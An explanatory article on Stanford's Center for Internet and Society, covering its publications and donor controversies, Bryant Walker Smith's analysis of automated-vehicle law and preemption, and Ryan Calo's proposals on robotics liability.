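# The Stanford Center for Internet and Society: its blog, events and publications

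## What the center is, what it publishes and who has paid for it

The Center for Internet and Society (CIS) is a technology law and policy program at Stanford Law School in California. The law professor Lawrence Lessig founded it in 2000. On its *About Us* page, the center says it aims to encourage decision makers to design both technology and law to further democratic values. Its subjects have included copyright, privacy, net neutrality (the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike), self-driving cars, robots and artificial intelligence.

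CIS also practiced law for much of its first decade. Jennifer Granick, its executive director from 2001 to 2007, founded a Cyberlaw Clinic and supervised its students, according to Just Security's *Jennifer Stisa Granick*. By late 2006 the center had added a Fair Use Project, which went to court for artists, scholars and filmmakers who needed to reuse copyrighted material. In January 2009 Stanford CIS still listed Lessig as director, with separate executive directors for the center and the Fair Use Project.

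The center is now much smaller. Barbara van Schewick, a Stanford professor of law and (by courtesy) of electrical engineering, directs it, and Elaine Adolfo is associate director. CIS names no other faculty or staff. It also has affiliates, who usually work for another institution. In July 2026 Stanford CIS's *People* listed 60 of them, 33 as non-residential fellows and 27 as affiliate scholars.

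### What it publishes

The blog is the center's least formal outlet. In a May 2026 post, *Comment to the California State Bar on AI-related proposed ethics rule changes*, the lawyer Riana Pfefferkorn (2026) described her comments to the State Bar, which regulates California's lawyers. The State Bar had proposed that lawyers verify every authority they cite, including any that an AI tool supplied. Pfefferkorn called this a good start but said the duties of competence and candor should also cover lawyers who offer false evidence because a deepfake fooled them.

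A separate publications list holds op-eds, court documents and longer papers, though some entries only introduce and link to a piece published elsewhere. Pfefferkorn's *Hey Platforms* has one paragraph about a new federal law on intimate images and a link to the technology news site Techdirt (2026), which published the full piece on May 19. Press items excerpt news stories that quote or mention someone connected with the center. One, Stanford CIS's *What may be next*, reproduces a radio interview van Schewick gave in January 2025, after a federal court struck down the national net neutrality rules.

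On April 5, 2017, CIS and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, hosted the last in a series of policy discussions. CIS has also hosted We Robot, a conference on robotics law. Its white papers are long reports that it issues itself, often before a journal version appears, such as Bryant Walker Smith's 2012 paper on the legality of automated vehicles. Testimony is given directly to officials, as when Lessig spoke on April 17, 2008 at a net neutrality hearing of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator (Stanford CIS, 2008).

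The blog is still active. Besides Pfefferkorn's comment, the 2026 posts that Stanford CIS lists include an analysis of 71 federal criminal cases involving AI and child sexual abuse material, and a warning to California about the conditions on $1.42 billion of federal broadband money. Affiliates do a good deal of the writing. Smith, an affiliate, posted in November 2025 on the patchwork of American laws for scooters and bicycles. Pfefferkorn, formerly on the center's staff, has worked for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) since the summer of 2024. Stanford HAI's *Riana Pfefferkorn* describes her as a CIS affiliate who "occasionally blogs" there.

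### When a work counts as the center's

CIS can most clearly claim work by its staff and resident fellows as its own. For example, Aleecia McDonald helped lead an effort to write a "Do Not Track" standard for web browsers while she was a residential fellow and then the center's privacy director.

An affiliate's work is less closely tied to CIS. Pfefferkorn works for HAI, not CIS, so her recent posts count as CIS output because CIS publishes them. CIS may not even have published a paper that an affiliate writes for a journal. Cross-posts have a weaker tie still, and several entries from 2013 had already appeared at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, or in *Wired*. A press item may record only a quotation. In Stanford CIS's *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, the reporter introduces Pfefferkorn as a policy fellow at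 HAI, so counting the story as CIS research would credit the wrong employer.

Some people fit more than one of these categories. Jonathan Mayer, who published a 2012 study of how Google tracked users of Apple's Safari browser, was then a CIS student fellow by Granick's account. A later funding application by the center called him a junior affiliate scholar. The label matters for money as well as credit, because CIS cited Mayer's work when it explained why it deserved settlement funds. A center that uses its affiliates' work to seek funding can hardly treat that work as beyond its donors' influence.

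### Exposure, use and effect

A work has had *exposure* when policymakers or reporters have quoted, republished or heard it. A clipping or a hearing record is enough to show this. *Use* means that a policymaker, court, teacher or reporter relied on what the work said. The evidence has to come from the user's own work, such as a footnote in an order, a syllabus, or a news story that adopts the argument. *Effect* means that a decision came out differently because of the work. This is the hardest to show. It requires the draft from before the work, the text from after it, and some reason to think that this work, rather than one of the many other submissions, made the difference.

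A count of press items measures only exposure. It gives a passing quotation the same weight as a story built on someone's research, and it doesn't measure what any official did next. It also depends on what the center chose to post and how widely an outlet syndicates. National Public Radio's interview with van Schewick, for instance, also ran on the site of KVPR (2025), a local station. Reading the items can show whether someone used the center's work. Stanford CIS's *Telecom Using Veterans As Props To Demonize California's New Net Neutrality Law* reproduces a story in which a reporter used an argument from van Schewick's blog that carriers wanting to help veterans could make unlimited plans cheaper for everyone, instead of exempting chosen apps from data caps. For use by a regulator, Stanford University's *Barbara Van Schewick* points to the FCC's net neutrality orders of 2010, 2015 and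 2024, but it is a faculty profile, and confirming its account would require checking the reasoning in the orders.

One way to test whether Pfefferkorn's comment to the State Bar had an effect is to compare the drafts before and after it. The comment period closed on May 4, 2026, and on June 12 the responsible committee approved revised proposals for a further 45 days of comment. State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records the changes to each rule. The rule on supervising assistants, for example, did not change. If language on deepfakes entered the competence or candor rule between the two drafts, that would suggest the comment had an effect, and a committee memo crediting the comment would come close to proving it.

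The effect of the center's work is often harder to trace. California took the broadband money that the CIS post had advised it to refuse, but disputed the conditions and said it still wanted to enforce its net neutrality law, Broadband Breakfast reported. It is unclear whether the post's warnings hardened the state's position on the conditions, because several advocacy groups were making the same argument.

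### Who has paid

CIS draws part of its budget from the law school. The rest has come from donors, foundation grants, attorney's fees won in litigation, and cy pres awards (class action settlement money that a court directs to an organization instead of class members). The center publishes each source's name and the year of its most recent support.

| Source | Names and latest year |
|---|---|
| Carmakers | BMW, Daimler, Nissan, Toyota, Volvo Cars (2013); Volkswagen/Audi (2014); Hyundai (2015) |
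| Car supplier and insurer | Bosch, State Farm (2013) |
| Technology companies | Google, Microsoft (2018); Facebook (2019) |
| Internet industry groups | California I.S.P. Association, National Internet Alliance (2010) |
| Foundations and research funders | Rose Foundation (2010); MacArthur Foundation, National Science Foundation, New Venture Fund, Stanford Cyber Initiative (2016); Knight Foundation (2019) |
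| Cy pres awards | Google Buzz, Netflix, Quantcast and Clearspring (2011); Google Referrer Header (2013); MyTechHelp (2015); *Fraley v. Facebook* (2016); Ashley Madison (2018) |

The list gives no amounts and may show only one year of a longer relationship. Google appears only under 2018, but Stanford Law School (2006) had already announced a $2 million pledge from the company. Lessig said then that the support would help balance copyright protection against creative license. The list has no entries after 2019, so it shows no recent corporate gift preceding the posts of 2026.

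### The dispute over Google's money

The case against the center is that money can influence its work without a bribe or even a request. A gift that pays for one CIS project frees law school funds for other uses, and those funds pay van Schewick's salary. The Tech Transparency Project's *Google Academics Inc. Update* made this argument in July 2017, after she objected to appearing in its database of Google-funded academics. It noted that she had written at least seven studies in support of net neutrality, long a key policy issue for Google. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, saw the danger in the unconscious choice of topics and conclusions. In The Intercept's *Tech Money Lurks Behind Government Privacy Conference* (2016), he said that companies court academics because privacy law has few clear rules and practitioners therefore rely heavily on them.

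An older funding statement by Stanford CIS thanked Google for "generous support" and said that the center avoided litigation involving the company to avoid a conflict of interest. The motive was respectable, but the rule strengthens the objection because it kept the center's own litigators from taking cases that involved a donor.

The Tech Transparency Project, one of the critics, has interests too, since its parent organization took money from Oracle, a Google adversary. The project's 2017 database also needed several corrections. In one case, it had counted papers by Annemarie Bridy, a CIS affiliate, as indirectly Google-funded, and removed them after she pointed out that CIS paid her nothing.

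An earlier round of the dispute concerned one sentence in a court filing. In September 2014 ProPublica's *Stanford Promises Not to Use Google Money for Privacy Research* reported that the filing described Google funding since 2013 as "specifically designated not be used for CIS's privacy work." James Grimmelmann, then a law professor at the University of Maryland, told ProPublica that this would be serious if it was a promise to a donor, because a researcher who starts on e-books may end up studying how publishers track readers. Granick, by then the center's director of civil liberties, answered that the phrase described internal budgeting, since CIS had other money for privacy that year and had asked Google to support different projects. In The Stanford Daily's *Law School refutes accusation that it segregates Google funding from privacy research* (2014), van Schewick said that nobody had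 made such a promise. Granick then conceded that she had drafted the sentence and that it did not match the center's policies.

Grimmelmann (2014) read the filing and withdrew the charge in *Stanford, Google, Privacy, Money, Ethics*. His correction shows that there was no such promise, but the context of the sentence is still awkward. It came from a passage meant to reassure the court about conflicts of interest, in an application for cy pres money from a privacy suit against Google. Grimmelmann thought CIS would have done better not to apply.

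Cy pres money raises its own difficulty because the defendant may help choose who receives it. In the leading example, users sued Google in 2010 for passing their search terms to the websites they clicked on, and the parties settled for $8.5 million. According to *Frank v. Gaos*, a case page by EPIC, a privacy group that opposed the settlement, about $3.2 million was for lawyers, administration and the named plaintiffs, and the other $5.3 million was for six organizations, including CIS. The rest of the class of about 129 million people would get nothing; splitting the $5.3 million equally would have given them about four cents each. Objectors pointed out that Google had already donated to some of the recipients and that three were universities the class lawyers had attended.

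The Ninth Circuit upheld the deal in *In re Google Referrer Header Privacy Litigation* (2017), holding that a prior connection alone does not disqualify a recipient. Judge Clifford Wallace dissented in part, noting that 47% of the settlement was going to the lawyers' alma maters. He would have had the trial judge question the lawyers under oath. The Supreme Court took the case to decide whether such settlements are fair but did not rule on that question. According to Justia's summary of *Frank v. Gaos* (2019), the justices vacated the approval because it was unclear whether any plaintiff had suffered an injury that allowed a suit.

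The parties then negotiated a $23 million settlement that paid class members directly, an average of $7.16 per claimant. The Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2023) provides for only one organization to receive money, a privacy group that would get any remainder that could not be distributed. CIS still lists the case as a 2013 award, but the docket in the Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* shows only proposals from would-be recipients that year and final approval in 2015. The money therefore probably never reached the center.

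When *Fortune* magazine accused Google and Facebook of using settlements to fund friendly groups, Granick (2012) responded in *No Surprise, CIS Reliably Sides With Users* that paying class members directly can be hugely expensive and dysfunctional. Direct payment later proved possible in this case, though only 2.6 million of an estimated 193 million people filed a claim.

The center generally replies that all donors give unrestricted gifts, that Stanford's rules protect researchers from sponsors who try to direct or suppress results, and that the law school's general budget pays for van Schewick's salary, research and travel, apart from trips that event organizers cover. In 2016 CIS also stated that it took no corporate money for its net neutrality work. This answers the charge that a donor could dictate a finding, and the record supports it. Mayer's Safari study led to a $22.5 million fine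 for Google, an outcome the company would not have chosen to fund.

The reply is weaker against the subtler charge. An unrestricted gift can still shape an agenda if the center describes its planned topics when asking for money, which Granick told ProPublica it often did, and a donor who dislikes the results can decline to give again. Separate budget lines also don't answer the objection that money is fungible, although by that logic a corporate gift to any part of a university taints all of it. If the center published the amounts and every year each donor gave, outsiders could judge how much it depended on each one. This missing information matters most for the carmakers, because five of the seven last gave in 2013, a year after the white paper on automated vehicles, and the list does not show whether any of them had given before it came out.

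## Automated driving: is it legal, and who is the driver?

In a 2012 white paper of about 100 pages, Bryant Walker Smith, then a fellow at CIS, concluded that automated vehicles were "probably legal" in the United States. He looked for laws that such a vehicle would break and found none that banned automated driving outright. Many people at the time assumed that self-driving cars were illegal. Wikipedia described them as illegal on most public roads, and a *New York Times* op-ed had called them illegal in all 50 states.

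### The argument, premise by premise

The argument starts from the principle that people may do whatever the law does not prohibit, so anyone who calls automated vehicles illegal has to name the rule against them. Smith told readers of the CIS blog in *Automated Vehicles are Probably Legal in the United States* that Nevada, Florida and California, which passed the first laws on the subject, had therefore regulated something already lawful rather than legalized it. Nevada, whose officials joined a CIS panel in 2012, required special registration for both the vehicle and its operator, while Arizona, where a similar bill had failed, required neither.

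The answer then depends on whether any law prohibits automated driving. In *Automated Vehicles are Probably Legal in the United States*, the version updated for a law journal, Smith (2014) looked for a prohibition in an international treaty, the federal rules for new vehicles, and the vehicle codes of all 50 states.

The 1949 Geneva Convention on Road Traffic requires every vehicle to have a driver who is "able to control" it at all times. The treaty has the force of a federal statute, so neither a state nor a federal agency can override it. Smith thought the research cars of 2012 easily met the requirement, because the person inside could start them, stop them and intervene at any point.

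The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets the federal safety standards that new vehicles must meet. Smith found nothing in them that generally prohibits automated vehicles, except possibly a rule about emergency flashers. This finding applies to ordinary cars with automation added, but not to cars built without a steering wheel or pedals. Companies were still asking Congress in 2026 to remove federal requirements for manual controls.

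State vehicle codes were the messiest of the three. Legislators wrote them for licensed humans who exercise judgment, and they often require drivers to be "reasonable" or "prudent". It is uncertain how such duties apply to a decision that an engineer made years before a crash. Rules on following distance could also cause legal problems for platoons of closely spaced vehicles. Smith judged that the codes might complicate automated driving but probably did not prohibit it. This conclusion suited the carmakers that donated to the center, though Smith also listed many unsolved problems.

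### The hard cases

New York required a driver to keep one hand on the steering wheel. Smith noticed that the rule did not require the driver to steer, so someone could comply by resting a hand on a wheel that was turning itself. The claim that no law bans automated driving therefore still holds, but only because "automated driving" includes cars with a person in the front seat. Such a rule effectively bans empty cars from driving themselves.

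The District of Columbia required "full time and attention" from drivers, and its new law on autonomous vehicles did not change that duty. A person might therefore have to watch the road more closely than the technology required. Even where no statute required attention, a jury could find an inattentive user negligent after a crash.

The argument is hardest to make for a car with nobody behind the wheel, because the treaty requires a driver. Smith argued that such a vehicle would probably comply if it performed at least as safely, reasonably and lawfully as a human driver. It would then be under control, whether its legal driver was "a human, a computer, or a company."

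This is a bold reading because Smith's test is how well the car behaves, while the treaty's is whether a driver is able to control it. The summary of his 2014 article more cautiously bases compliance on a human's ability to intervene. Modern robotaxis may not meet that condition. Waymo, Google's former self-driving project, told senators in 2026 that its remote assistants give its cars guidance but do not drive them.

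Smith also predicted that the technology would affect how the treaty is read far more than the treaty would affect the technology. He was right in practice, as Waymo was giving more than 400,000 rides a week with no one at the wheel by early 2026. This makes a court less likely to read the treaty as a ban, though it does not settle what the treaty means.

The 2014 article also offered draft wording for states that wanted to clarify their law, and made five modest recommendations. One was for NHTSA to say what it planned to regulate and when. Another was for regulators and standards bodies to agree on a common vocabulary, and Smith was already helping to write one.

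### The six levels of automation

In December 2013, Smith told CIS readers in *SAE Levels of Driving Automation* that SAE International, an engineering standards body, would soon publish a 12-page report defining six levels of automation. An SAE committee, not CIS, drew up the levels, though Smith served on the committee with experts from industry and government. NHTSA, which had issued its own scale in 2013, adopted SAE's in 2016.

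| Level | Name | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automation | Drives |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Drives, with help on either steering or speed |
| 2 | Partial automation | Supervises constantly while the system steers and controls speed |
| 3 | Conditional automation | Takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | High automation | Nothing, within the conditions the system is designed for |
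| 5 | Full automation | Nothing, anywhere a human could drive |

The important legal distinction is between Levels 2 and 3. Only vehicles at Level 3 and above have an automated driving system, meaning hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task while engaged. At Level 2 the human is still the driver, even with both hands off the wheel.

Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, argued against numbered levels of automation in *A Critique of NHTSA and SAE "Levels" of self-driving*, an essay from about 2014. He thought a numbered scale did harm by leading regulators to expect the technology to advance one level at a time, and perhaps to write that expectation into law. One of the first products on sale, a slow campus shuttle from the French company Induct, had no steering wheel and had already skipped the lower levels. Mercedes sold a traffic-jam system that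 was faster and worked on more roads but needed constant supervision. Templeton could not rank the two because each did things the other could not. He wanted descriptions such as "eyes free on the highway," which name the conditions as well as the human's role.

Later events partly support Templeton. He expected Level 4 to describe most vehicles for decades, and Waymo's service is Level 4 and limited to particular cities. Tesla has taken the route he distrusted, selling a Level 2 system to the public and presenting its robotaxi software as an evolution of it. But the levels specify whether a human must be watching, which his road categories don't emphasize and which courts and police need to know after a crash. Senator Ed Markey relied on the same distinction in 2026 when he complained that Tesla misleads buyers by calling its Level 2 system "Full Self-Driving."

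### The company as driver

The levels specify when a human stops driving but not who is legally the driver after that. Smith left three candidates open in 2012 and chose one of them in his testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee on February 4, 2026. In *Written Testimony of Professor Bryant Walker Smith*, Smith (2026) said that no vehicle is really "driverless," because the companies that develop and deploy automated vehicles are their drivers. A company drives through machine agents, such as its software, and human agents, such as the remote assistants who help a stuck car. Waymo calls its technology the "Waymo Driver," but on Smith's account the company is the driver.

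The most immediate consequence of treating the company as the driver is for liability. An injured person can ask whether the company drove with reasonable care, without having to find a careless human in the car. Tesla's vice president of vehicle engineering, Lars Moravy, came close to agreeing with this view when he said Tesla would accept responsibility for a software error "much in the same way that a driver takes liability," according to SlashGear's *Tesla And Waymo Push Back On Robotaxi Critics*. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, gave a similar assurance about hardware and software failures.

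These promises are narrower than they sound. A company that accepts responsibility only for "errors" can still dispute what counts as one, and a contract may keep the dispute out of court. Waymo's riders must agree to binding arbitration. Three weeks later, in written answers to senators (*Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record*), Smith (2026) called forced arbitration a betrayal of public trust and described a 2019 crash to show what can stay hidden in arbitration. A driver relying on Tesla's driver assistance ran a stop sign, killed one person and seriously injured another. The victims could sue only because they were not Tesla customers and had not signed an arbitration clause. Tesla maintained for years that it lacked key crash data, until an independent expert recovered it from the car. The jury's verdict included $200 million in punitive damages.

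The same logic applies to traffic tickets. Local officials want to know how to penalize an automated driving company for the everyday violations that other drivers are ticketed for. An officer who stops an empty car has nobody to give a ticket to, but a city could send the ticket to the company if the law treated the company as the driver.

Smith also warned that vehicles, which stay on the road for decades, can outlast the standards they were built to and even their manufacturers. He therefore told the committee that a company's safety case, its documented argument that a vehicle is acceptably safe, should be challenged and revised for as long as the vehicle is in use.

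Automation would also enlarge NHTSA's job. Under federal law, a car with worn brakes or an unbelted passenger is not necessarily defective. But if the car shouldn't be driven in that condition, a system that drives it anyway could be defective. Poor maintenance, which is mostly a matter for the states, would then also become a federal concern. Smith doubted that the agency could cope, comparing its entire staff to that of one Amazon warehouse.

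Smith's proposal for judging safety in advance is more debatable. Proving a system safe takes millions of miles of driving, so he would have regulators judge whether the company is trustworthy, based on whether it explains its reasoning, admits failures and makes amends. His example of failure is Cruise, a robotaxi company whose car dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in 2023. Cruise showed regulators video of a human driver hitting her first and did not mention the dragging. The example supports his point, but the problem came to light after the injury, and Smith does not explain how a regulator would have spotted it beforehand. Waymo can also reply that it has now driven enough miles to provide direct evidence of safety. Peña (2026), in *Written Testimony*, reported nearly 200 million miles without a human driver, with a tenth as many crashes causing serious injury or death as human drivers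 would have had over the same distance in the same conditions. Judging trustworthiness is more useful for newcomers that have no such record.

### The dispute over preemption

Preemption means that federal law displaces state or local law. Smith called it "profoundly short-sighted" for automated driving, though he said he believed in the technology. The other three witnesses, from Waymo, Tesla and their trade association, wanted Congress to create a national framework.

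Peña argued that fragmented state rules create uncertainty and slow investment. He asked Congress to require a safety case from every manufacturer, set up a national repository of crash data and drop the requirement for manual controls in vehicles designed to drive themselves. In *Testimony of Lars Moravy*, Moravy (2026) compared the moment to 1958, when Congress created the Federal Aviation Administration, a step he said helped make American aviation the world's standard. Both warned that China would set the rules if the United States did not.

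Jeff Farrah, the trade association's chief executive, praised the laws on deploying automated vehicles that twenty-six states had by then in *Testimony of Jeff Farrah* (2026). But he said that only the federal government can set uniform rules for a vehicle's design, construction and performance, and that a federal law doing so would complement state law.

States have traditionally licensed and policed drivers, while the federal government has regulated vehicles. Automation blurs this division. Software that drives is part of the vehicle, which suggests federal regulation. But if the company behind the software is the driver, as Smith maintains, the states also have a claim to regulate it. His defense of state power therefore relies a good deal on his theory of the driver, although he does not present it that way.

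His main objection, based on past cases, was that preemption would produce lawsuits instead of certainty. Congress said in the vehicle safety act of 1966 that meeting federal standards does not shield a manufacturer from liability for injuries. The Supreme Court nevertheless blocked a suit over a missing airbag, because the federal standard had let carmakers choose between airbags and automatic seatbelts. It later allowed a suit over a missing shoulder belt, although the standard had given carmakers a choice there too. Since that seemingly plain clause took decades to interpret, a long one about a new technology is unlikely to provide more certainty.

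Smith then listed twelve questions about the preemption language in the SELF DRIVE Act, a House bill that included many of the association's priorities. He asked, for example, whether a state could require an automated driving company to hold the equivalent of a driver's license, and whether it could make a company update its safety case after ten years. He also asked how a provision that would stop states from prohibiting a manufacturer from offering automated vehicles for sale fits with another that would preserve state laws relating to their sale. These questions are strong evidence against the bill but weaker evidence against preemption in general, since a better draft might answer all twelve. However, Smith said that he had read many versions over the years and found every one unclear.

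He also made a political argument for letting communities set their own rules, and even ban the vehicles. People who feel they have some control, he said, are less likely to revolt against the technology altogether. He would advise any town against a ban, but he wanted the town to have the choice.

The industry's best reply is that conflicting rules delay cars that might prevent deaths and injuries, which is true if Waymo's crash figures hold up elsewhere. Smith answered that Canada and Australia have half the American death rate per mile without fleets of robotaxis, so the United States could prevent many of those deaths now by other means. That is true, but it is a reason to pursue those means as well as robotaxis. His better evidence is that Waymo grew under very different rules in California and Texas, so state rules plainly did not stop the company, though they may have slowed it.

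The aviation comparison is also awkward for the industry, because federal officials certify an aircraft design before airlines can fly it, whereas Farrah wanted manufacturers to keep certifying their own cars. And Congress could grant much of what the companies requested, including the data repository and the changes to manual controls, without displacing any state law.

The two sides conflict directly over manual controls. Smith wanted firefighters and police to be able to move a stranded vehicle themselves, with safeguards, and he thought the House bill might stop both NHTSA and the states from requiring the controls those responders would need. He had in mind a December 2025 power outage in San Francisco that disabled traffic signals. Waymo's cars added to the gridlock because requests for help overwhelmed its remote staff. A federal advisory committee of which Smith was vice-chair had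 warned of almost exactly this problem a year before.

### How the senators responded, and where the law stands

Senators of both parties were broadly friendly to the industry and to some kind of federal law, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Senate Commerce Holds Long-Awaited AV Hearing*. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman, blamed a patchwork of state laws for slowing the technology and wanted the next highway bill to include a federal framework. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat, also favored a strong federal approach but thought the highway bill was the wrong place for it. She pointed out that NHTSA had lost a quarter of its employees in a year.

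Some of Smith's concerns had support in both parties. Cantwell and the Republican Bernie Moreno pressed the companies on arbitration. Eric Schmitt, also a Republican, asked what room a federal framework would leave for local differences, and Farrah said states and cities would still have a role. Markey objected that some of Waymo's remote assistants work in the Philippines. After the hearing, three Democrats sent Smith written questions, and two of them asked about the dangers of preemption.

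Congress had still not settled the matter by late 2026. In May the House transportation committee approved a five-year, $580 billion highway bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, with only one member of each party opposed. Wilson (2026) reported in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* that critics said it would clear the way for untested automated vehicles. After Democrats won the House in November, advocacy groups urged the party to start again. Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to chair the committee, refused, saying there was no time. Congress had meanwhile extended the existing highway law to December 11, as Wilson (2026) explained in *What You Missed in the Transportation Reauthorization This Summer*.

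Other federal efforts were at an early stage. The Trump administration was developing safety requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). In July, Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, introduced a House bill to keep the vehicles from obstructing emergency crews, a problem Smith had stressed. In October, Aued's *Tuesday's Headlines Do the Robot* (2026) still described cities and states as filling a gap left by the federal government.

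The highway bill ran into trouble over money, and Cantwell had her own reasons for keeping automated vehicles out of it, so it would be a mistake to credit Smith with the delay.

### How far the work traveled

The white paper cannot have prompted the laws in Nevada, Florida and California, because all three states had acted before Smith finished it. It could only have influenced later laws, and a statute that copied his draft wording would be good evidence that it did. Many of the 26 state laws authorize Level 4 or 5 vehicles and require them to obey traffic rules, but that general resemblance is not enough to show influence, because legislators could have arrived at those provisions without reading him. The phrase "probably legal" was Smith's, and he gave that reading of the law its fullest early defense, but companies that put cars on the road also helped make it the accepted one.

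The SAE levels have the clearest record of use. NHTSA adopted them, and Farrah based his 2026 testimony on them while arguing for the kind of federal law Smith distrusted. SAE and its committee deserve most of the credit, though CIS gave the levels some early publicity.

Land Line, a trucking magazine, quoted the Senate testimony's line about safety as a lifelong commitment, and the Eno Center summarized Smith's argument at length. The Senate Commerce Committee, in *Cantwell Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing on Autonomous Vehicles*, and the Eno Center both identified Smith as an associate professor of law at the University of South Carolina, and neither presented the testimony as Stanford's work. Smith wrote his answers to the senators on the University of South Carolina's letterhead.

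CIS's role was to publish Smith's spoken statement on its blog, as *Opening Statement of Professor Bryant Walker Smith* (Smith, 2026). He had also written there about Waymo's traffic jams, days after the San Francisco outage. In footnotes to his written answers to the senators' questions, Smith cited both posts and a third from 2024 on the state of federal law.

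## Robotics law: the posts, panels and conferences

Ryan Calo, another CIS fellow, asked whether robots in general would strain the law in ways that the internet had not. Calo was a residential fellow in 2009 and directed the center's Consumer Privacy Project by 2011, before becoming a law professor at the University of Washington. While at CIS, he proposed legal immunity for the makers of some robots. His 2014 essay on internet law and his proposal for a federal robotics commission came after he left.

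Calo was more interested in practical questions about robots than in whether a machine could hold rights or bear blame, which legal writers had often asked. He wanted to know, for example, who pays when a household robot breaks something and whether any federal agency understands the software involved.

### What internet law left open

In *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission*, Calo (2014) described robots as machines that sense the world, process what they sense and then act on it. Under this definition, a laptop with a camera is not a robot because it does not act, and a remote-controlled car with a camera is not one because it does not process what it senses.

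Calo's 2014 essay *A Horse of a Different Color* recalled how the early internet had unsettled the courts. They had to decide, for example, which state's courts could hear a dispute when the buyer and the website's owner were in different places. Twenty years later many of those questions had answers, but the companies and armed forces that built the internet were moving into robotics. The title alludes to a jibe by the judge Frank Easterbrook. In 1996, as the University of Washington's *Robotics and the law* (2015) recounts, he compared the study of internet law to "the law of the horse," a topic too miscellaneous to be a field of its own.

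Calo thought robotics did deserve separate study, and gave three reasons in the longer article behind the essay (Calo, 2015). Robots combine data with the power to do physical harm, do things nobody anticipated, and blur the line between a person and an instrument.

The physical harm matters because courts have largely protected software companies from lawsuits. Under the economic loss doctrine, a customer whose software fails can usually recover only what the sales contract allows, unless the failure injures someone. Section 230, a 1996 federal law, protects websites from liability for what their users post, but Calo doubted that a company would get the same protection if a drone app from its store hurt someone.

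Unanticipated behavior is a problem because the law often assigns blame based on what a person intended or could foresee. Calo's example was a program by the artist Darius Kazemi that bought random things on Amazon. If it bought something that was illegal where Kazemi lived, many criminal statutes would not apply to him, because they require intent. As an example of the blurred line, soldiers have reportedly risked their lives to save a military robot.

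The novelist Cory Doctorow replied that he could not think of a legal principle that would suit robots but not computers. Neil Richards, a law professor, and Bill Smart, a roboticist, called robots sophisticated tools, essentially no different from a hammer. Doctorow's objection works well against the example of Kazemi's program, which has no body. Physical harm is a better dividing line, but courts had already heard product liability suits over faulty software in cars and radiation machines. The new problem was limited to machines that anyone can reprogram and that can also hurt people, a problem Calo (2011) had already identified in *Open Robotics*.

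In *The Path of Robotics Law*, Yale law professor Jack Balkin built on Calo's account but drew different lessons from internet law. He stressed what he called the substitution effect. According to a summary posted by Stanford CIS, people may treat a robot as a person for some purposes and as an object for others. On this view, the blurred line between person and object depends as much on how people use a robot as on how it is built.

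### Immunity for the makers of open robots

The immunity proposal grew out of a panel on the legal challenges of robotics, which Calo moderated at Stanford Law School on November 12, 2009. Opinio Juris' *Robotics and the Law Panel at Stanford Law School* lists the speakers as Kenneth Anderson, a law professor at American University interested in robots and war; Paul Saffo, a Stanford consulting professor and columnist; and Daniel Siciliano, an associate dean at the law school.

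In the CIS blog post *Robotics & The Law*, Calo (2009) credited Anderson with the point that military contractors were already largely immune from suits over the weapons they built, while makers of household robots would have no such protection. He also credited Anderson with the point that the first buyers of household robots were likely to include elderly and disabled people, who would make sympathetic plaintiffs. Calo complained that some people, after seeing press coverage, thought he wanted total immunity for robot makers.

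The finished article, *Open Robotics*, distinguishes open robots from closed ones. An open robot has no set job, runs software from any source and has parts that its owner can change. The Roomba vacuum cleaner is closed, because it has one task and runs its maker's software.

Calo starts from the premise that openness speeds up innovation. Personal computers succeeded partly because outsiders could write programs for them that the manufacturers had never thought of. He drew here on the work of internet law scholar Jonathan Zittrain and of van Schewick.

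He then argued that openness exposes a manufacturer to more lawsuits. If an owner rewires a Roomba and it causes an accident, the maker can blame the alteration. The maker of an open robot has no such defense, because it sold the machine to be altered. It may also be impossible to tell whether the hardware, the operating system or an app caused the accident.

In *Will Robots Be 'Generative'?*, Calo (2010) warned CIS readers that the rules that protect computer companies would not help robot makers, because the harm would be physical. Nobody can sue Microsoft for a lost term paper, but courts would see things differently "when Word can touch you." Investors would then prefer closed robots, or put their money into countries with fewer lawsuits, such as Japan and South Korea.

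Calo therefore wanted Congress to bar suits against makers of open robots over injuries caused by the owner's choice of task, outside software or altered hardware. If someone else's "yard work" program made a robot break a neighbor's fence, neither the owner nor the neighbor could sue the manufacturer. He modeled the immunity on Section 230 and a 2005 law that shields gun makers from suits over what people do with guns. It might be temporary, and it would not cover app developers, because they usually know what their programs are for. Owners might have to carry insurance, priced by how strong, mobile and autonomous the robot was.

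The main objection is that immunity weakens the incentive to build safe robots. Calo raised this himself, so he rejected blanket immunity for robot makers. A company would still be liable if an unmodified robot running its own software hurt someone, or if its negligent design was entirely to blame. He also noted that scholars disagree about how much liability improves safety.

This answers the objection for accidents with an obvious cause, but Calo had argued that many would have none. For those, the article gives two incompatible rules. In one passage, the immunity applies only when the user or outside software was clearly responsible. In another, the victim cannot sue without showing that the problem was clearly related to the robot's design. Under the second rule, injured people would bear their own losses when the cause was unclear. Insurance might not cover those losses either, because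 an owner could buy a cheap policy and later add a dangerous part.

Liability was also probably not the main obstacle to household robots. Stanford CIS excerpted a blog post that introduced Calo's article and observed that even folding laundry was still very hard for a robot.

The proposal is compatible with Smith's view that the company behind an automated car is its driver. A robotaxi is a closed robot in Calo's sense because its passengers cannot reprogram it.

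### A federal body for robotics expertise

Calo had moved to the University of Washington by September 2014, when the Brookings Institution published his commission paper. He argued that federal agencies were dealing with robots one at a time and without enough expertise. When Toyota owners reported that their cars had accelerated unexpectedly, NHTSA could not untangle the software from the hardware and had to ask NASA, which cleared the software in 2011. The Federal Aviation Administration at first tried to avoid the privacy questions that drones raised, because its expertise was in safety.

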